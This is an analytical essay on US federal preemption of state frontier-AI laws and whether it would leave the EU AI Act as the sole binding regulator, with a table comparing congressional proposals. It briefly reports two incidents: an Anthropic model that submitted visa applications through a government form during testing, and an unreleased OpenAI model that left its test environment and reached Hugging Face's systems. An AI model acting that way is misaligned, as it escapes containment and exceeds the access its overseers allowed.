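# Would Preempting US State AI Laws Leave the EU as the Only Binding Regulator of Frontier AI?

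## Background: who makes rules for frontier AI in the United States and Europe

The United States has no federal statute on the most capable AI models. The laws that address them come from three states and the European Union. Some people in the American debate argue that if Congress blocks the state laws without replacing them, the EU will set the only binding rules for models that American companies build.

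Opponents answer that the EU's duties are weak, late or easy to avoid. Who is right about a given bill depends a good deal on a few legal terms, because Congress can block state law in several ways and a government can press a company to act even when no law requires it to.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also specify in a statute which other kinds of state law no longer apply. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) examined earlier technologies, from nuclear power to food labels, and found that Congress does not typically remove state rules without setting a federal standard in their place. For example, after Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food in 2016, Congress barred all such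 state requirements and replaced them with a far weaker national standard.

A moratorium, by contrast, is a federal bar on enforcing state laws for a set period, and it need not replace them with a federal rule. In 1998, Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, without creating a federal tax in their place. It extended the bar several times and made it permanent in 2016, so a moratorium that its sponsors describe as temporary can become permanent. The AI moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have lasted ten years and, as Fu and Phillips-Robins note, also had no federal replacement.

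They also read Supreme Court precedent to mean that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private companies in that field. It is uncertain how far this would constrain an AI moratorium. In 1978 Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines and, in the same law, barred states from regulating airline rates, routes and services, a ban still in force.

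When Congress sets a rule, it can be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The federal minimum wage is a floor. Covered employers must pay at least the federal rate, and many states require a higher one. Federal nutrition labeling rules are a ceiling. In the late 1980s, numerous states began considering labeling bills, and food manufacturers lobbied for a single national label. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

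If a federal law set a floor, stricter state AI laws would survive. If it set a ceiling, the federal rule would replace those laws, so the EU would not be the only binding regulator. The EU would be alone only if state laws were preempted with no federal rule to replace them, or with one too weak to matter.

### Which models and which companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models, and the law usually identifies it by the amount of computation used to train it. Legislators count arithmetic operations because a developer knows that number before anyone has tested what the model can do. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a tenth of that amount, 10^25. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate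 smaller models directly.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 federal draft would have counted a company as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, while the state laws use a revenue test only to identify "large" frontier developers.

Few companies meet these thresholds. Training a frontier model requires very large spending on research and data centers, while serving each additional customer costs relatively little, so the business favors a few large firms that sell worldwide. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the field at "roughly five frontier labs". The companies that come up in nearly every American bill or accord are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), all American. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are close behind. A European rule on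 frontier models therefore applies mostly to companies from outside Europe, and a decision by Congress about California's law changes the same companies' obligations in the United States.

### The laws in question

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm, chiefly in a published safety framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires incident reporting and creates an oversight office. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and limit those risks under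 the supervision of the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

The state laws are less strict than some legislators first wanted. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills the following summer dropped its most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing scope, definitions and core obligations. This similarity weakens the complaint that developers face a patchwork of state rules, at least for frontier AI.

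That complaint is stronger when applied to state AI law as a whole. According to the same commentary, there were over 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and almost 150 enactments. Most state AI laws deal with particular uses, such as sexual deepfakes or political advertising, and have little to do with frontier models. A bill that preempts "state AI laws" may cover all of these, but the argument about the EU concerns only the few that govern how companies develop and release the most capable models.

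### What makes a rule binding

A binding rule is a legal duty that a public body or court can enforce against a developer without its consent. A rule does not have to be strict to be binding. Even a duty to publish a single document is binding if a regulator can fine a company for failing to publish it. A company's promise to stop dangerous training, however sweeping, is not binding if the company can drop it at will.

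The most prominent American safety measure of 2026 is not binding by this definition. It is an accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord describes legislation as something that "may make sense" over time.

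Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Illinois requires a similar outside audit by statute, so a company cannot withdraw from the requirement.

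Voluntary testing is harder to classify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. In August 2026 the White House added a framework under which developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before launch. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who sees a "de facto licensing regime" emerging.

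Accounts of the framework describe a voluntary review, whereas a developer that needs a license breaks the law by operating without one. Thierer may still be right that the review feels like a license to a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check what happens to a company that declines.

Political pressure can look more like law than either of these. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form during testing. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a "rare effort" by this administration to exert more power over developers.

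The task force described reporting as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. However, its statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to Axios reporting cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Participants in the task force's first official meeting, held days later, discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Reporting does not become binding because an official calls it mandatory, but it would be binding if the administration identified a statute that allowed it to penalize failures to report.

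The federal government has already used such a power once. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive was binding because export control law applies whether or not a company agrees to it. It restricted who could use the models but did not regulate how Anthropic assessed or limited their risks. Taken literally, the claim that the EU would have the "only binding rules" is therefore too broad. A more defensible claim is that the EU would have the only binding safety rules written for frontier models.

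The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Providers can use it to show that they comply with duties in the AI Act, which are binding whether or not a provider signs the code.

### From the Senate vote to December 2026

- July 1, 2025: the Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill.
- September 2025: Governor Newsom signs SB 53 in California.
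- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order, on December 11, that creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens some states' federal funding. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act the same month.
- March 2026: the White House recommends that Congress pass a light national framework and preempt state AI laws that it considers cumbersome.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives only restricted access to Mythos, a model with a reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in Washington's attitude to AI risk from this announcement.
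- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulate a draft Great American AI Act, which would pair federal duties for frontier developers with, in the words of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a three-year preemption.
- July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs the Illinois law on July 6. On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduce a narrower successor to the draft, the FRONTIER Act.
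- August 2, 2026: the European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.
- September 2026: eleven AI bills have cleared committee over the summer and none has reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on September 17. The White House accord follows on September 29.
- December 2026: three frontier AI bills are before members of Congress, two of them new.

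The executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to sue states and to look for funding they could withhold, but it did not itself preempt any state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal move of this kind, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Illinois enacted its statute seven months after the order.

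Congress could override the state laws, but the bills have moved away from doing so. The FRONTIER Act of July would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favored the bill. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) found that the other two proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, do the same. Democrats, who wrote most of this text, take control of Congress in January 2027. The White House asked for preemption in March, but as of December 6, 2026, Congress has not displaced the state laws, and no federal frontier AI statute is in force.

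## What the argument says and who makes it

The claim that preemption would put American models under European rules rests on five premises:

1. Preemption removes the state laws on frontier models.
2. No federal rule replaces them.
3. No other binding rule covers the same risks.
4. EU law binds American developers.
5. EU law shapes what those developers do at home as well as in Europe.

Premises 1 to 4 are enough to conclude that the EU would be the only binding regulator of frontier models. The larger claim, that Brussels would set the rules for American models, also needs premise 5. If developers could comply in Europe and ignore EU requirements everywhere else, the EU would be the only regulator but would change little about the models Americans use.

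Whether premises 1 and 2 hold depends on the text of a bill. Congress's actions do not affect premises 4 and 5, because EU law does not depend on what American states require. Preemption would remove the American rules that now apply alongside the European ones, but it would give the EU no new power.

This numbered version is a reconstruction. People in the American debate usually assert two or three of the premises and leave the conclusion unstated. The vendor Tech Jacks Solutions comes fairly close to making the whole argument in a post about a US framework that would preempt state laws while recommending no new federal duties. It concludes that companies would have fewer obligations under the framework than under either the EU's law or the present state laws, and that their EU duties would stay the same. But it describes the US and EU systems as "parallel tracks" and does not claim that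 Europe would end up governing American models.

### Critics of bare preemption

Safety advocates have focused on premises 1 and 2. Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy", wrote in July 2026 that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". The Carnegie Endowment said much of the confusion in the 2025 debate arose because no federal rule was on offer, so people argued for and against preemption in the abstract.

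Neither objects to preemption as such. Bullock would accept Congress displacing the three state frontier laws if it also imposed robust federal duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. An essay from LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that Congress preempt fairly narrow categories of state law over a period of years. Bullock's main reason for wanting a federal law is domestic: Washington has far more regulatory capacity than any state and needs to start building AI expertise now, a point he credits to the policy writer Anton Leicht.

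Other opponents of the moratorium had different worries. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called blanket preemption "pro-immunity for Big Tech". He compared it to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A conservative commentary at Fox News objected that the moratorium would override state efforts to curb technology companies "with no federal safeguards to replace them".

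These arguments may have mattered more than any about frontier models. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, published days after the Senate vote, credits Carson's group, LawAI and the advocacy group Encode with helping turn Senator Marsha Blackburn against the measure. Blackburn had agreed to a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of creators' likenesses. She withdrew her support after LawAI published an analysis suggesting the exemptions might not work. The newsletter's author thought a moratorium confined to laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

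If that guess is right, it suggests why safety advocates would find an argument about the EU useful. Fewer members of Congress are inclined to defend the frontier laws than child safety laws, but a legislator who cares little about extreme risks may still dislike having a foreign regulator oversee American companies.

Jeff Le, who runs a technology policy consultancy, said he had heard this dislike from lawmakers of both parties. He told Gross, in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, that "American constituents should be overseen by American rules", and that without such rules the situation becomes "very complicated". In the same article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, predicted that Washington would do little and that most of the action would come from industry or the EU. This is a looser claim than saying the EU would be the only binding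 regulator, since Gadinis expected companies to organize some form of self-regulation.

Some people concerned with AI safety have seen European influence as an opportunity. While the AI Office was still drafting its rules for general-purpose models, the forum post *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* predicted that the EU's codes would become "the de facto compliance baseline". The post gave this prediction, which is premise 5, as a reason for experts outside Europe to send in comments.

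### Thierer's squeeze

On May 21, 2025, after a House committee had approved the moratorium, Adam Thierer told a House subcommittee that American developers risked being caught between the "Brussels Effect" of overzealous European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local mandates (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony*). The Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because companies apply them everywhere or because other governments copy them.

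According to Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, Republican members at the hearing attacked the AI Act and stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Thierer quoted Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the full committee, who had warned against regulating "like Europe or California regulates".

Thierer's remedy was the moratorium, which he called a "learning period". He cited as precedents the 1998 ban on internet access taxes and a 2004 law that kept regulators from burdening the new commercial human spaceflight industry. He urged Congress to address the pressure from both the states and Europe, but the only specific measure he gave it dealt with the states. Had the moratorium passed, developers would still have faced pressure from Europe, with no American frontier law alongside it, which is the outcome that critics of bare preemption can warn about.

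Thierer would dispute premise 3. He told the subcommittee that consumer protection, civil rights, product defect and common law already cover harms from AI, and that Congress could still add federal rules. He accepts that European rules put pressure on American companies, but denies that a moratorium would leave those companies otherwise unregulated.

In September 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium, Thierer (2025) proposed a larger federal role in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He asked Congress to expressly preempt state rules on frontier models and to give oversight to CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with whatever extra authority and funding Congress chose. He also allowed for "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements. His proposal would make premise 2 false only if the federal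 role included binding duties as well as voluntary testing.

The September testimony also changed Europe's role in the argument. Thierer warned of the "Europeanization" of American policy, meaning that states were importing European-style rules. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later served in the government, had given the same warning in February in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025), which described a wave of state bills that would impose onerous rules on the makers and users of many kinds of AI.

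Preemption would stop states from copying the EU's AI Act, but it would not stop companies from applying the Act's requirements to their whole business. If the danger is that developers will follow the Act because there are no American rules alongside it, preempting state laws without setting a federal standard makes the problem worse.

### The case for a federal standard

Kevin Frazier and Thierer came closer to the full argument in August 2025, in the R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*. They quote Holland & Knight lawyers who expected that, without a federal policy, makers of healthcare AI would be guided by stricter jurisdictions, "like a California, like the European Union". This connects premise 2 to premise 5, although the lawyers were discussing medical products, not frontier models.

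The essay is aimed at California, and it ends by calling on Congress to act before one state's preferences become the national default. It also quotes President Trump's warning that without a single federal standard "the most restrictive state will be the one that rules". The same reasoning applies to Europe, although the essay doesn't make that argument. If companies follow the strictest large jurisdiction and Congress preempts California's laws, the EU is the obvious next jurisdiction for them to follow.

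Representatives Obernolte and Trahan made the point more diplomatically when they introduced their June 2026 draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that other nations were shaping AI standards around their own interests and that the United States "shouldn't cede that ground", but they did not name the EU. They proposed a national standard with published safety plans, incident reports, audits and penalties, which would have made premise 2 false.

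The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also wants Congress to govern how companies develop models and leave states free to police harmful uses, but it would place much lighter duties on developers. Its proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, suggests that developers of base models disclose who built a model, when they released it, what it is for, which languages it supports and on what terms people may use it. A federal office would test for dangerous capabilities, but developers would have no duty to limit catastrophic risk. Such a statute would be a binding federal rule, but premise 2 would remain true of the risks that the state frontier laws address.

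The roadmap makes its case without referring to Europe. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, cites the EU as a good example because it does not let its member states write contradictory AI rules, and argues that Congress should not let 50 states do so either. Barry Scannell, an Irish lawyer, accepts the comparison but argues in *The executive order that proved Brussels right?* that the EU centralizes to impose common protections, while President Trump's order of December 2025 centralizes to stop states from regulating. A single national rulebook answers the argument that preemption would leave the EU as the sole binding regulator only if it contains substantive requirements.

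Ball also favors a federal framework, but in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* he wrote that his doubts about its political prospects had grown since he left government. Those doubts matter for anyone who uses fear of EU regulation to argue for preemption, because a bill that begins as preemption plus a federal standard can lose the standard in negotiation.

### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

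OpenAI took a different approach in a letter of August 11, 2025, the month before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat frontier developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

Because either step would have been enough, a developer could have satisfied California through CAISI without signing the EU code. Under the request, signing the code would also have sufficed, with no stated test of whether the company then followed it. OpenAI would have qualified both ways, since it had announced the week before that it would sign the code and was already working with CAISI.

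Both alternatives were voluntary, so a developer could have avoided legal duties in California by making a promise elsewhere. If California had accepted, it would have given up some of its authority to Europe without an act of Congress.

In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer, that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws, and that startups could not afford to comply. It did not object to following rules written abroad, and referred to safety frameworks that the US government and "our democratic allies" were already advancing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) presented the letter as a sign that the Brussels effect might reach US state legislatures. It also reported that OpenAI had earlier lobbied the Commission to weaken the Code.

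Critics thought the company was looking for an easier regulator. *The Safe Harbor Trap* called the request "regulatory arbitrage" aimed at bills such as SB 53. Frazier and Thierer thought the request could be a useful first step. Their essay for the R Street Institute presented the plan mainly as a way to let the federal government set the ground rules, and said little about the European code, which would have served equally well.

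The letter partly supports premise 5. A developer that expects to meet the EU Code anyway has good reason to ask other governments to accept it. OpenAI told California that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that the state was considering. Vivien Peaden, a technology lawyer, said of the EU Code in *EU’s new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard* (Gross, 2025), "Even though it's not mandatory, guess what? People will start following." But the letter is evidence of what OpenAI wanted from California, and is little evidence of how the company treats its American users.

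It is also a poor guide to what OpenAI wants now. OpenAI asked California on August 22, 2026, to strengthen SB 53 with monitoring during training and tougher cybersecurity rules, according to Alex Goryachev (2026). In July, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had left its testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the added costs could become a "moat" protecting established developers from newcomers.

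### A shared complaint with different remedies

People who want more AI regulation and people who want less can both urge a member of Congress not to leave the matter to Europe, while asking for opposite votes on the same bill. For a safety advocate, the problem is depending on a foreign regulator that answers to Europeans and might relax its rules for European reasons. The advocate wants to keep the state laws until Congress passes something at least as strong. For an industry group, the problem is complying with European rules that it considers excessive. The group wants a lighter federal standard to replace the state laws.

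A binding federal standard, even a light one, would end the EU's position as sole regulator, but it would do much less about premise 5. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's privacy law. If so, a weaker federal standard would leave the EU's rules still shaping products. The industry's remedy would do little to address its own complaint unless Washington also persuades the EU to accept compliance with US rules as equivalent or to soften its law.

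American officials have tried persuasion, with Vice President JD Vance calling the AI Act "excessive". European policymakers feared new tariffs or the loss of security guarantees. In The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", noted that the EU still made no concessions on technology regulation in that summer's trade deal. She cited widespread support in Europe for its digital laws.

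That support points to a weakness in the argument. It appeals to national pride, but a rule's foreign origin does not show that the rule is bad. At the May 2025 hearing, Trahan called it "false and disingenuous" to blame EU regulation for Europe's shortage of large technology firms, and said Americans would be wise to study how Europe protects consumers online. Peter Salib, a law professor whom Gross interviewed, thought Europe's strict approach seriously harmed innovation, but noted that the AI Act was too new to explain much. Its duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun to apply.

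The content of the EU's rules also gives little support to the idea that they are alien. CSIS found that the state laws and the EU's code share a core of published safety plans, risk assessment and mitigation, and that nearly all of them include security measures. Someone who approves of SB 53 will have trouble calling similar requirements intolerable just because the European Commission enforces them.

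A better form of the objection is about accountability. Americans cannot vote out the people who write EU law, and a European regulator has no duty to put American safety first, so Americans have a reason to want their own rule even if the European one is sensible. This matters less to a reader who mainly wants frontier models regulated competently, because the EU would still do that if the argument's premises are right. A safety advocate who thinks the EU's duties are weak would object instead that preemption would leave American models close to unregulated.

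## How to read a preemption proposal: what it removes and what replaces it

The argument that preemption would leave the EU as the only binding regulator of frontier AI assumes that a bill removes state laws on frontier models (premise 1) and puts no federal rule in their place (premise 2). Whether a bill does either depends on its wording, which its title and press release often describe badly. Most proposals since 2025 fail to meet at least one of these premises, and the three frontier bills before members of Congress in December 2026 meet neither.

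### What the state laws require

The three state laws impose similar requirements. A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework that explains how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to lower that risk, and how it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

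The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally. California requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers often run their strongest models in-house before releasing them, and the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was unreleased.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risks. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California and Illinois protect employees who raise concerns. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both states also require developers to tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep current ownership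 information on file with a state agency. Only Illinois requires an outside audit.

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A law passed in Illinois's spring session takes effect on that same January 1 unless its text sets another date. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

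These duties are lighter than they may sound. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, written in cursory and general terms, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand more. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

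A preemption bill would remove a modest amount of existing regulation. It could also stop states from adding more, which Bullock considers the greater loss.

### Five things to find in the text

1. The operative verb. A bill that preempts state laws "relating to" AI would cover any law with a connection to the subject. One that preempts laws that "expressly" regulate AI would cover only those that name it. Most verbs fall somewhere between the two, and courts decide where.
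2. The object. "AI systems" takes in hiring software and chatbots. "Catastrophic-risk transparency" takes in little beyond the three frontier laws.
3. The savings clauses, which list the state laws that survive. Nearly every proposal spares generally applicable law, but that does nothing for SB 53, because SB 53 was written for AI.
4. The duration. The start date matters as much as the end date, since a bill can cancel state duties on the day it becomes law and give companies a year to meet the federal ones.
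5. The federal duty and its enforcer. A voluntary testing program, a study or a larger agency budget puts no obligation on a developer. A reader should look for something that the developer must do, a penalty for not doing it and an official who can impose that penalty.

The table applies these checks to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Duration | Federal duties and enforcer | Premises 1 and 2 |
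|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Bars enforcement | Ten years, later five | None | Both hold |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | None unless a court strikes a law down | No end date | None | 1 fails |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Removes them, with other laws on model development | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors; Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | 1 holds, 2 fails |
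| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Removes them or bars additions to them | No end date in the sponsors' summary | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders; Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | 1 holds at least in part, 2 fails |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Keeps stronger state laws | Not applicable | Outside evaluation, power to block dangerous models; Commerce Department | Both fail |
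| MONITOR Act | Keeps stronger state laws | Not applicable | Federal approval before release; Commerce Department | Both fail |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Keeps stronger state laws | Not applicable | Government testing and safety standards; Commerce Department | Both fail |

### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium, which offered no federal replacement for state laws, is the proposal that most clearly meets both premises. It would have kept states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have enforced laws that facilitated AI and generally applicable laws.

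None of the three frontier laws was in force when the Senate voted in July 2025. A Carnegie Endowment review from that month treated SB 53 and the RAISE Act as bills, alongside a similar one in Michigan. All three bills would have required large developers to publish safety protocols. The moratorium would have made such laws unenforceable before any developer had to comply with one.

Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of a budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Commerce Committee responded by changing the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program. California could have kept its power to regulate by giving up the money, so premise 1 would have been true only of the states that accepted the money.

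Tying the moratorium to funding also helped with the constitutional doubt that Fu and Phillips-Robins raised about barring state laws without regulating private companies. The main precedent is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court held that Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot tell a state legislature which laws to pass, and that a valid preemption clause must work as a rule about private conduct.

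A clause worded as an order to states can still be valid. The Court said that the 1978 ban on state airline regulation is valid because, in effect, it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject to federal limits. Defenders of an AI moratorium could claim that it likewise gives developers a right to build models free of state rules. The comparison is imperfect because airlines remained under federal safety regulation, whereas frontier developers would have had no federal safety rules. A bare moratorium would therefore have faced a serious lawsuit, but its defenders would have had a reasonable argument.

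Congress could also fix the problem by adding disclosure duties as light as those in a16z's roadmap, which would regulate private conduct and so might satisfy the Court. The constitutional limit therefore protects better against a bill with no federal duties than against one with trivial duties.

### The executive order and the White House's request to Congress

Executive Order 14365 could not itself preempt state law. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation from an agency that Congress has authorized to issue one. The Justice Department task force created by the order has to persuade courts that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal law.

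Neither theory fits the frontier laws well. There is no federal statute on frontier AI for them to conflict with, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California animal welfare law whose costs fell mostly on farms in other states. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Congress has never clearly given the commission authority over AI models, so such a standard would probably be challenged in court too.

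The task force has not stopped the main state law, California's SB 53. In November 2026, eleven months after the order, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined how California should implement it. Premise 1 is therefore false for the order, and would become true only if the Justice Department started winning cases against the state laws on frontier AI.

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a minimally burdensome national standard. The order could do neither. States would have kept zoning, control over their own use of AI, and their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers. They would have lost the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate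 phenomenon".

That line would remove all three frontier laws, because they regulate how companies develop and manage models. The request included no statutory text and recommended no new federal duties for frontier developers. If Congress had enacted the request unchanged, both premises would have held.

Dean Ball's proposed statute, *Be It Enacted*, would have preempted certain kinds of state AI law. In return, it offered states and safety advocates a requirement that the largest developers be open about how they manage severe risks. Premise 2 fails for a bill like this as long as the transparency requirement remains after negotiation.

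### The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

The June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan was the first congressional proposal covered here to combine broad preemption with substantial federal duties. For three years, it would have stopped states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would have spared generally applicable laws, as well as rules on what happens after deployment, such as how companies sell or use a product.

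DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could preempt the three frontier laws. Its effect on other state laws was less certain. No existing preemption statute uses the clause's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no settled reading to follow. Some commentators thought the phrase covered only the frontier laws and later laws like them.

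Bullock thinks a court would have gone further. The draft defined development to include choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds. Courts interpreting comparable federal statutes have asked what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal slaughterhouse law overrode a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots could be preempted if a company could obey it only by retraining its model.

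On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have preempted parts of a Texas law against building AI systems for child sexual abuse material, California's AB 2013, Colorado's rules on automated decisions and some of California's privacy regulations. Bullock was unsure about the many state laws on child safety and chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum also expected the boundary to be hard to draw, since many state laws put duties on both a system's developer and the business that uses it.

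In return, the draft would have required published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, mostly modeled on the state laws. Large frontier developers would also have had to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year, with further reviews every six months. The auditor would have judged whether the company's precautions were adequate and whether it had followed the law. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

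The draft had gaps. It protected only whistleblowers who reported violations of federal law, and Bullock notes that state laws already protect such reports. The penalties were clear for a company that failed to hire an auditor or refused it access to records, but not for one that changed nothing after a critical audit. Even so, the draft imposed binding duties in the areas that the state laws cover. Premise 1 would have held under the June draft, but premise 2 would not.

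### Bullock's case for a narrower trade

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced, but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It went well beyond the "one-to-one preemption" he would accept, removing much more than it replaced. For example, it would have preempted state child safety rules without adding federal ones.

His larger objection was that the draft would have blocked future state laws on model development from 2027 through 2029. Bullock expects models to become more dangerous in those years and states to pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026. Since states have found it far easier than Congress to legislate on AI, he feared that the country would be stuck indefinitely with a framework designed for the models of 2026. A three-year limit only partly protects against this, because Congress can extend it.

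Bullock thinks federal duties would matter even though developers already owe similar ones to California, mostly because the federal government needs its own capacity. He thinks AI might create serious national security risks within ten years, or possibly within two, and that an agency cannot acquire the expertise to manage them in a few months during an emergency.

Under the June draft, CAISI would have become a regulator with $100 million a year. It could have set minimum requirements for audits, written rules on conflicts of interest and revoked auditors' licenses. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which might have forced xAI to publish a more informative one.

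All of this depends on an agency that wants to do the job. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown skepticism about AI safety concerns. He still thinks the law would be worth having, because the legal powers would already exist if a later shock changed the administration's mind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that a proposed federal testing requirement would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that, with so few frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

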